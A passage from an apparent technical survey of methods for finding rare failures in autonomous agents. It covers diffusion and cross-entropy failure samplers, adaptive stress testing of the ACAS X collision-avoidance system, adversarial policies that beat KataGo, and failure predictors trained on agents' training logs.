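| Second car arrives from | Collisions per million random runs | Diffusion: samples that collide | Cross-entropy: samples that collide | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
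|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | none |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 93 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |

The diffusion model did best from the south, where collisions are rarest. There, collisions were about 150,000 times as common in its samples as in random runs, and the cross-entropy method found none. From the other three directions, more than 98% of the diffusion samples were harmless. A tester would still need about 210,000 runs with the trained model to collect 1,000 collisions from the north, compared with 1.3 million random runs.

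Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate in the north to a trade-off, because a sampler that tries many kinds of failure includes some that are less likely to cause a collision. Chance also limits the rate, because the model sets only the measurement errors. The second car's behaviour and the first car's destination vary at random, so the same errors can cause a collision in one run and not in the next. The diffusion model did better on coverage, beating the cross-entropy method from every direction, though it still missed more than half of the neighbourhoods in the west.

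The car under test follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets its acceleration, and the researchers chose a noise level to produce a reasonable number of collisions. Delecki and colleagues also tested hand-written controllers. The samplers treat the agent as a black box, so they would run unchanged on a neural policy, but these results don't show how well the samplers would cover its failures. A neural policy might fail in many small, scattered regions that are harder for a generative model to learn.

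### A sampler fast enough to use while driving

Each diffusion sample takes 1,000 denoising steps, which is too slow for a moving car. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) therefore distilled each model into one that needs a single step. They drew 200,000 samples from the slow model and trained the fast one to imitate them, while also training another network to tell the two models' samples apart. Generating 1,000 samples then took 0.28 seconds instead of 25.

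The fast models lost coverage in every direction. For the north, coverage fell from 90% to 20%, while the share of samples that collided rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, because the fast model had concentrated on a few likely collisions. In a staged loop, the most common failures can crowd out the rest. A similar problem had appeared earlier, when the group tried to train one model for all four directions. Collisions from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model covered the other directions poorly.

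While the car is still far enough from the intersection, the planner uses the fast model at each decision to generate 200 sequences of measurement errors. It simulates them and keeps the 40 that bring the cars closest together. It then chooses accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from every position the other car reaches in those 40 simulations. In 130,000 simulated crossings, the planner had 11 collisions and the original controller had 29. Each failed to reach the destination within the time limit in about 86% of runs.

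The reduction in collisions is statistically significant, but the samples show only how the original controller fails. A tester would have to train a new sampler on the new planner to learn how its 11 collisions happened and what others are possible.

### Choosing disturbances step by step

The diffusion samplers generate a whole sequence of disturbances before the run begins. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer instead choose each disturbance during the run, based on the current state. A small neural network takes the state and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the tester draws the next disturbance. For the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it produced falls on both sides even though it used only one bell curve at a time.

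This method is designed for risk estimation. If d is the true probability of a disturbance in a given state and q is its probability under the proposal, the weight of a whole run is the product of d/q over all its steps, so small mismatches compound quickly. Over 200 steps, the weight is about 17,000 if every ratio is 1.05 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.95. To keep the weights from becoming this extreme, the method fits the network to a collection of runs that it updates gradually. A new run replaces an old one with a probability that depends on how plausible and how close to failure each is. A strict pass/fail rule would reject nearly all the early runs, so the method uses a smooth approximation, which again requires a graded severity measure.

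Delecki and colleagues compared estimates from 50,000 runs with a reference value from 10 million random runs. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials, as a percentage of the reference value.

| System | Failures per million runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 59 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
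| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 22 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 66 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The new method had the smallest error on all four systems, though only by a modest margin on the two aircraft. The cross-entropy method did worse than random testing on the F-16, which shows that using an adaptive proposal can be worse than not using one if it fits the failures badly.

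### Neural bridge sampling

Four years earlier, Sinha and colleagues had estimated the risk of a rare event by dividing it into more common ones. Suppose an agent fails once in a million runs. If the tester can define 20 stages between ordinary runs and failures, each half as probable as the one before, the risk is ½ to the 20th power, or about 1 in a million. The tester can estimate each factor of ½ from a modest number of runs.

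Neural bridge sampling makes the stages gradual. At each stage, it multiplies the probability of a scenario by exp(−β × margin), where β starts at zero and increases. As β grows, scenarios far from failure become less likely, until mainly failures remain. The method moves its samples from one stage to the next by following gradients, which show how to change a scenario to bring the agent closer to failure. It estimates each factor from the overlap between neighbouring stages, and increases that overlap by training a normalising flow, a reversible neural network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a standard bell curve. Because the flow is reversible, the method can calculate the flow's probabilities exactly, as importance sampling requires.

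Sinha and colleagues tried neural bridge sampling on two learned agents that race a car using images of the track. The agents' average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but their risks of a disastrous score were about 25 and 9.5 in a million. Neural bridge sampling clearly showed which agent was safer, while random testing with the same number of runs didn't. The team also tested a neural controller that other researchers had formally verified for a car starting from rest. When they gave the car a tiny random initial speed, which the proof didn't cover, the controller missed its performance target about 16 times in a million.

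Delecki and colleagues object that the method needs a simulator that can supply gradients. The racing simulator couldn't, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the agent's score that takes little compute to run, and took gradients from that. Such a model can replace the simulator's gradients if it is accurate enough to guide the samples. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several later methods that train normalising flows as proposal distributions, including one that fits a sequence of flows to smaller and smaller nested events.

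### Searching a model of recorded traffic

The samplers above need a scenario distribution to start from. A bell curve may be adequate for sensor noise, but no simple formula describes how other drivers behave. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, learned a distribution of driving behavior from nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban traffic. Their system, STRIVE, uses a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each vehicle's movements into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and can turn such codes back into movements. Codes with high probability under the model produce ordinary driving.

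STRIVE starts with a real eight-second scene and leaves the first two seconds unchanged. An optimiser then adjusts the latent codes of all the other vehicles until one collides with the car under test, while a penalty discourages unlikely codes. The recordings contain no collisions, so a strong penalty on every vehicle would make collisions hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore relax the penalty for the vehicle closest to colliding, which means the model constrains the vehicle that causes the crash less than any other.

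A second optimisation checks whether the car could have avoided the collision. If it finds no safe path, for example because several vehicles box the car in, STRIVE discards the scenario. For a rule-based planner, the search caused collisions in 27% of the selected scenes, up from 1% before the changes, and 87% of those collisions were avoidable. Many were head-on or from behind and exposed a basic flaw, the planner's inability to change lanes.

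Fixing the planner's other weaknesses was harder. When Rempe and colleagues tuned its settings on both generated and ordinary scenes, its collision rate fell from 69% to 51% on new generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. Using separate settings for dangerous situations avoided that increase and still lowered the rate on generated scenes to 54%.

STRIVE's traffic model learns only from human driving, not from the agent, so it can be used to test any planner. However, every scenario requires a new search, which took six to seven minutes for ten vehicles. A failure sampler trained against the agent produces scenarios quickly but needs retraining when the agent changes. STRIVE also returns at most one collision per starting scene, without a weight, so its results can't give a failure rate.

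Later systems use diffusion models to generate traffic. In their intersection paper, Wang and colleagues describe AdvDiffuser and DrivingGen, which learn from driving logs or video, and SAFE-SIM, which makes a chosen vehicle drive aggressively. They object that AdvDiffuser and DrivingGen need many recorded failures, which are scarce for a new driving system. This objection doesn't apply to STRIVE, which creates collisions by searching for them.

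### Test generators trained during the search

Simulators can be so slow that even 50,000 runs are impractical. WOGAN, a test generator from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, works with a few hundred. It is based on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces examples and a second network, the critic, compares them with real ones. Ordinary networks of this kind often collapse, so that the generator keeps producing the same few examples. WOGAN uses a variant that tends to produce more varied examples by minimising the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the generated distribution into the target.

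WOGAN aims to sample all failing tests equally often, regardless of how likely each is in use. For the parking agent, the scooter would then appear once in about 400 samples instead of once in 4,200. The proportions in the samples therefore don't measure real risk.

WOGAN starts with random tests, then trains the generator mainly on those that came closest to failure, selecting them more strictly as fewer tests remain. Another network, the analyser, predicts the margin of each generated test, and the agent runs only on tests whose predicted margin is small enough. The analyser is in effect a failure predictor, but it learns from the tests instead of the agent's training log.

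*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) gave its test generator, WOGAN, two hours to find roads on which a simulated lane-keeping system leaves its lane. WOGAN found 31 failing roads on average, compared with 22 for Frenetic, a genetic algorithm that modifies earlier roads, and 9 for random testing. WOGAN's failing roads were less varied than those of the other two. Frenetic's may have been more varied partly because the set-up let it build longer and more complicated roads.

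In the later study, Peltomäki and Porres evaluated the finished generators on 16 benchmarks. The generators' tests came closer to causing failure than random tests on all 16, with little or no loss of variety on ten. The loss was large for an F-16 problem with only three inputs, where the diversity score fell from 0.92 to 0.52. Some loss is unavoidable because dangerous tests occupy only a small part of the possible inputs. WOGAN also ranked first in a 2024 competition for testing drone flights, although the judges scored the tests it ran while learning, not the finished generator.

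### Severity measures, data and simulator runs

| Method | What it needs besides a simulator | Cost in the experiments | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Graded severity, scenario probabilities | 50,000 to 100,000 runs | Failures and a risk estimate |
| Diffusion sampler | Graded severity, a source of random scenarios | 50,000 to 100,000 runs | Many kinds of failure |
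| State-dependent proposal | Graded severity, disturbance probabilities, access to the state | 50,000 runs | A risk estimate |
| Neural bridge sampling | Graded severity, scenario probabilities, gradients or a substitute | 50,000 to 100,000 runs | A risk estimate |
| STRIVE | Recorded traffic and maps | 6 to 7 minutes per scenario | Avoidable collisions |
| WOGAN | Graded severity | 300 to 1,500 runs | Varied failing tests |

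Which method is practical often depends on how many runs it needs. One lane-keeping test in WOGAN's simulator takes 30 to 40 seconds, so on one machine 300 tests would take about three hours and 100,000 would take about 40 days.

A failure predictor trained on the agent's log needs far fewer new runs, but outside testers may not have the log. The generative methods need only the finished agent. Their developers compared them with random testing, the cross-entropy method and various optimisers, but not with a predictor trained on such a log. A company that has both the log and a fast simulator therefore can't tell from these experiments which approach would find more failures for the same effort.

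## Searching for the worst case

Failure predictors and most failure samplers rely on the scenario distribution, so they seldom reach extremely rare scenarios. Worst-case analysis ignores how likely each scenario is. An optimiser changes the scenario, runs the agent, and keeps the changes that made the agent do worse.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the program that builds the parking agent's training and test scenarios nearly always puts a parked car on each side of the free bay. The agent can learn to steer for the gap between two cars without learning what the painted lines mean, and still do as well in tests as in training. If both neighbouring bays are empty in 1 scenario in 10 million, hitting something every time this happens adds only 1 in 10 million to the agent's failure rate.

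That figure is correct for the scenario distribution, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would do in a new, half-empty car park. A failure predictor wouldn't help much either, because a log of 270,000 training episodes would almost certainly contain no such scenario. An optimiser is more likely to find one, because it can remove one neighbouring car and, if the agent then parks less accurately, keep that change and try removing the other.

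### Mazes in which a good navigator gets lost

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, looked for this kind of hidden weakness in agents that had to find a goal in a 3D maze, seen from a first-person view. Uesato and Kumar, who also worked on the failure predictor, were co-authors. A program generated the mazes, and on average the agents did as well as people.

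The optimiser changed the structure of the maze to minimise the agent's expected reward. In navigation tasks of this kind, the reward counts how often the agent reaches the goal, so a reward near zero means that the agent hardly ever reaches it. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) describes a version in which the agent restarts at a random place after each success and has to find the goal again before time runs out.

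The search was derivative-free, meaning that it used only the scores of the mazes it tried. A wall is either there or not, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. A simple search of this type runs the agent several times in each maze in a batch, keeps the mazes with the lowest average reward, makes small changes to their walls and repeats.

Ruderman and colleagues found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, and that the probability stayed high in such mazes after many of the walls were removed.

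The wall removal matters because a search for low reward could simply have produced very difficult mazes, which would reveal little about the agent. Taking away a wall can open a route but never close one, so each simplified maze was at least as solvable as the one before. An agent that had learned to explore should have improved. (Later work has built solvability checks into the search itself.)

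Mazes found by searching for one agent's failures also made other agents fail, including agents with significantly different architectures. This suggests a shared cause, such as the mazes they all trained on. If each network had its own random weaknesses, a maze chosen to make one agent fail should have been ordinary for the others. These results don't measure how often the agents fail.

### The lowest reward or the likeliest failure

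A search for the worst case can have either of two objectives:

- Lowest reward: choose the scenario x that minimises the agent's expected reward, whatever p(x) is.
- Likeliest failure: choose the scenario x that maximises p(x), among those in which the agent fails.

For the parking agent, a search for the lowest reward should find the collision with the scooter, if running it over is penalized most, and a search for the most likely failure should find the collision with the bollard. Neither would find the wall scrapes, which make up most of the collisions. Each objective has a single best answer, which helps explain why adaptive stress testing covered so few of the lunar lander's failures.

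### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement-learning problem. The learner controls the surroundings of the agent under test, while the agent stays fixed. The paper describes the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The state is that of the whole simulator, including the agent under test, and the action is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step.

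The learner's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner scores highest by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. This holds only if the bonus is large enough, as an example with three-step runs shows.

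| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely collision | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 95.4 |
| Unlikely collision | 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | −9.9 | −9.9 | 90.1 |
| Near miss at 1 metre | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |

Without a bonus for collisions, the near miss scores highest, so the learner would end up with a run in which nothing went wrong. The bonus makes any collision score higher than any near miss, while more likely collisions still score higher than less likely ones. A tester who can't measure the miss distance can subtract a large constant instead, but then the learner isn't rewarded for getting closer to a collision.

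### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near mid-air collision, as defined by the distance limits in the first section, as a failure. The basic method requires the learner to observe the system's internal state, but the US aviation regulator had supplied ACAS X as compiled software that hid it.

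They solved this by letting the learner choose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and that setting seeds avoids controlling each model explicitly. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the learner can use the list of seeds so far in place of the hidden state.

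The learner explores these lists with Monte Carlo tree search. At each point it has visited before, it picks the seed with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it has tried that seed there, and c sets how strongly it favours seeds it has seldom tried. At a new point it finishes the run with random seeds, then updates the averages along the path. It also limits how fast it adds new seeds. With the settings in these experiments, it would have tried about 25 different seeds at a point after 100 visits. Seeds are arbitrary labels, and seed 42 produces nothing like seed 41, so the learner can't fine-tune a disturbance. It can only go back to a promising opening and try other continuations.

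The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of American radar data. It used 2,000 runs per encounter and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. In the other 82, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed one. In some of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the upper one.

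With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 encounters out of 100. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends by exchanging messages between pairs of aircraft. In one encounter, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system instructed them all to keep the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. The search had no information about the fault, so finding it is good evidence that the search can find real design faults.

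The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same seeds, and rewarded the learner when one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X is safer overall, but to avoid unnecessary alerts it warns pilots later, and that delay caused some of its failures when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

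### Learned opponents

In a two-player game, the opponent's moves are the scenario, so a tester can search for the worst case by training an opponent to beat one fixed agent. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. In 2020, Adam Gleave and others trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. AIhub reports that the humanoids did well against normal and even random opponents but extremely badly against the adversaries, which didn't look like challenging opponents. A person would have had trouble finding this weakness by hand.

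Those humanoids were below human level, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary plays only legal moves and learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, which it cannot inspect.

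A new adversary loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it learns slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against versions from early in KataGo's training and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. They then increased KataGo's search, which they measure in visits. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

The first adversary the researchers trained beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

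Repeating the attack on the patched version exposed a very different weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

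The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

### Go programs trained to resist the attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 at a low search setting. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

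Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. Finally, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network.

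| Defended program | Visits | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks again used a ring of stones, varying its size, position or contents in ways a person could easily handle. The exception, the 91% result, was a new attack in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

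The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and training the adversary for longer didn't help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games. Engineers who repaired a fault and then replayed the scenarios that had exposed it would have concluded that the repair had worked. To check, they need to run a new search against the repaired agent.

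Researchers don't yet know whether enough rounds of attack and defence would remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues agree that a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest both finding attacks with less computing and using different training methods.

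### Failures that transfer between agents

The Go attacks transfer between programs, as the maze failures do, but at much lower rates without further training. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It won 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 visits. After more training against the vision transformer, it won 78%, even though that program was searching far more deeply. A tester who only replays another agent's failures can therefore find a weakness but may badly underestimate how serious it is.

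People adapt the attack more successfully. One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

Transfer also gives clues to the cause of a weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. But the vision transformer has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. An opponent identical to the agent may never create the positions the agent misjudges. Attacks can also transfer poorly, even between versions of KataGo. One that worked on an early version did poorly against later ones, and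 the attack on the final version did poorly against the early one.

### The cost of searching

A worst-case search has to run the agent on every scenario it considers, whereas a failure predictor can assess scenarios without running it. Each scenario usually needs several runs, because chance affects the outcome. If an agent fails in a maze half the time, 20 runs estimate its failure rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Testing 1,000 mazes this way takes 20,000 runs and still can't reliably distinguish mazes of similar difficulty. The ring attack on KataGo took 2,223 days of graphics-card time, or about six years on a single card.

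Lee and colleagues answer the objection by comparing the methods on computing time instead of the number of runs. On the same laptop, tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

This reply is weaker when a run returns only a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in Go, where a new adversary loses. They got around it by starting the adversary against weaker versions of KataGo, much as Uesato and colleagues had used less reliable humanoids to learn about reliable ones. A developer who has kept earlier versions of an agent can do the same.

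### Implausible scenarios

Another common objection is that an unconstrained optimiser will find absurd scenarios. Lee and colleagues accept that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. Finding such a collision doesn't help the engineers improve the agent.

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by favouring likely disturbances, but its estimates of likelihood are only as good as its disturbance model. Some of the near-collisions it found involved a pilot who suddenly flew towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulator left out. Making ACAS X intervene earlier in these cases would cause more unnecessary alerts, so engineers still have to decide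 which failures are worth preventing.

Ruderman and colleagues' mazes are informative even if the maze generator would rarely produce them, because an agent that can't find the goal in a simple maze hasn't learned to navigate in general. The Go results support a similar argument, because the adversary plays only legal moves and provokes mistakes that a human player would avoid.

The probability of a failure can also change once other people know about it. Human players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai as well as KataGo. Opponents can now deliberately create positions that almost never arose in ordinary play.

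## Do failures during training foretell the finished agent's failures?

A failure predictor trained on an agent's log is useful only if earlier versions of the agent failed in the same sorts of scenario as the finished one. This was true of Uesato and colleagues' ten agents, but it need not be true of others. Training might fix every weakness that appears in the log and leave only new ones. For example, a parking agent might learn to brake earlier on ice, then start stopping short of the bay in the dry. And if most recorded failures came from bad luck or exploration noise, the predictor could learn little from them about any version of the agent.

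The assumption could also be true simply because some scenarios, such as narrow bays, are hard for every driver. A log full of failures in narrow bays may then only show which scenarios are difficult, and an engineer could have listed those without a log.

### Searching from recorded failures

Biagiola and Tonella built their tool, INDAGO, on the assumption that an agent's failures during training are representative of its failures once trained. They tested it on three simulated tasks that later studies have reused. In Parking, a car must reach a given bay in a 20-bay car park. In Humanoid, a body must walk without falling, starting from joint positions and velocities described by 47 numbers. In DonkeyCar, a car steers by camera along a road built from 12 instructions. Each agent trained until it had passed 100 episodes in a row.

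INDAGO's failure predictor is a small neural network that learns to classify logged scenarios as passes or failures. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' network, it doesn't receive the stage of training as an input, so Biagiola and Tonella dropped the first 10% to 50% of each log. They preferred a predictor with few false alarms, even if it missed many failures. The network they chose for Parking caught only 17% of the failures in held-out log data, and 24% of its alarms were correct.

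Where Uesato and colleagues picked the top scorer from a random batch, INDAGO edits scenarios to raise the score, in one of two ways:

- Hill climbing starts with one scenario, tries a set of small changes, keeps the best and repeats. To decide what to change, it computes the gradient of the score with respect to each input, a method called saliency. If turning the parked car's starting direction would raise the score fastest, it turns the car.
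- A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of scenarios, combines parts of the high-scoring ones and mutates the results.

Both can start from random scenarios or from recorded failures. The agent runs only on the scenario that the search finally returns. The table gives the average number of failures over ten campaigns, in which each search proposed 100 scenarios.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
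|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato and colleagues' sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random scenarios | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random scenarios | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing from recorded failures, which found 50% more failures than sampling on average. The failing scenarios were also 78% more varied, and the agent's behaviour in them 74% more varied. The genetic algorithm found more failures, but they were more alike.

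INDAGO found more failures because of where its searches started. When started from random scenarios, both searches found fewer failures in total than sampling did. In Parking, replaying recorded failures beat every search. These results support the most local form of the assumption, that the finished agent still fails in or very near some of the scenarios where its earlier versions failed.

A second experiment found that near misses in training also helped to locate later failures, even when the recorded failures rarely recurred. Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents under easier conditions, with no parked cars, smaller variations in the humanoid's pose and gentler bends. Replaying the recorded failures produced only one or two failures per task. Few failures remained in two of the logs, so the researchers trained a predictor on how close each episode came to failing, for example how far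 the car strayed from the middle of the road. Hill climbing on the predictor's scores, starting from random scenarios, found 3 failures in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in DonkeyCar, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for random testing.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, gave INDAGO's genetic search a second objective to keep it from returning many versions of the same fault. Their version, INDAGO-NEXUS, also rewards scenarios that differ from those already selected, and usually works best when it picks a compromise between the two objectives. They counted distinct failures by clustering the agent's failing trajectories. In Parking, INDAGO-NEXUS found 7 distinct failures in a typical campaign, compared with INDAGO's 5, although it found fewer failures overall (10 compared with 14.5). In DonkeyCar, it found 5.5 distinct failures compared with 3. In Humanoid, both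 found one.

### Rerunning the log with the finished agent

The most direct check on the assumption is to run the finished agent on logged scenarios, without using a predictor, and compare each new outcome with the recorded one. Xu and colleagues did this for the same three tasks. Earlier evaluations of these predictors had used the recorded outcomes as ground truth.

About 2% of the outcomes changed in Parking, 8% in Humanoid and 10% in DonkeyCar. These percentages make the log look more reliable than it is, because nearly all the logged episodes passed both times. In Parking, about 118 of the 4,547 rerun scenarios (2.6%) had been failures, and 71 of those passed when rerun. The last three rows of the table come from the same calculation for each task.

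| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failures that became passes | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passes that became failures | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of recorded failures that no longer failed | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Share of recorded passes that now failed | 0.5% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| Share of the finished agent's failures that the log recorded as passes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

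In two of the three tasks, the finished agent passed most of the scenarios that the log recorded as failures. But the log is very informative. In Parking, the finished agent was almost 90 times as likely to fail in a scenario recorded as a failure as in one recorded as a pass. In the other two tasks, it was about 10 times as likely.

Chance explains some of the changes. If an agent fails in a scenario with probability 0.3, two runs of the same agent will give a failure followed by a pass 21% of the time, and a pass followed by a failure just as often. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many changes in each direction. In Humanoid the two counts, 439 and 406, are so close that chance could account for most of them. Training might also have taught the agent to pass some scenarios and caused it to fail a similar number, and a single rerun per scenario isn't enough to tell these explanations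 apart.

In Parking, by contrast, failures became passes more than three times as often as the reverse. Biagiola and Tonella treated its simulator as deterministic, so most of those 71 changes from failure to pass probably came from either a better agent or the end of exploration noise. In DonkeyCar, however, the finished agent failed on slightly more of the logged roads than its earlier versions had (12.8% against 11.5%), so the final version wasn't the best one for these roads.

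The last row of the table matters most for coverage because it shows that between 30% and 57% of the finished agent's failures were in scenarios the agent had passed during training. Replaying recorded failures misses all of these, but a predictor can still find them if similar scenarios in the log ended in failure.

### Imagining the episode

INDAGO's predictor learns only from each scenario and its final outcome. The log usually also contains the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. To use this information, Xu and colleagues built DreamTest on a world model, which predicts how an episode would unfold.

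The world model keeps a running summary of the situation. In ordinary uses it starts from real observations, but a candidate test hasn't happened yet, so one network turns the scenario directly into a starting summary. At each step, the model then predicts

- the agent's next action, which it has learned to imitate from the log,
- the next observation and reward,
- the probability that the episode ends at this step, and
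- the probability that it ended in failure, if it did end.

At each step, the model receives the scenario along with its predictions from the previous step, so a bend further down the road is still in its input when the car in the generated episode reaches it. Neither the simulator nor the real agent has to run. Because each step includes some randomness, the model generates several episodes for each scenario.

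The score of one imagined episode is

score = sum over the steps of (probability that the episode ends at this step) × (predicted probability of failure if it does)

Suppose an imagined parking attempt has three steps. If it reaches a step, its probability of ending there is 0.1 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The attempt therefore ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. If the failure predictions for the three steps are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, weighting them by these probabilities gives a score of 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.47. DreamTest averages this score over all the imagined episodes.

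The weights are needed because the model learns to predict failure only from the final moments of logged episodes, so its predictions for the middle of an episode are guesses about a situation it never trained on. In the example, taking the highest prediction would give 0.9 and taking the last would give 0.1. Both rules ranked scenarios less accurately than weighting did in the experiments.

### How well the predictors rank scenarios

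When a predictor flags scenarios as dangerous, its precision is the share of flagged scenarios in which the agent fails, and its recall is the share of all failures that it flags. Flagging more scenarios raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking of scenarios by predicted risk scores 1, and a random ranking scores the agent's failure rate, so AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

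| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| INDAGO's classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Best predictor other than DreamTest | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

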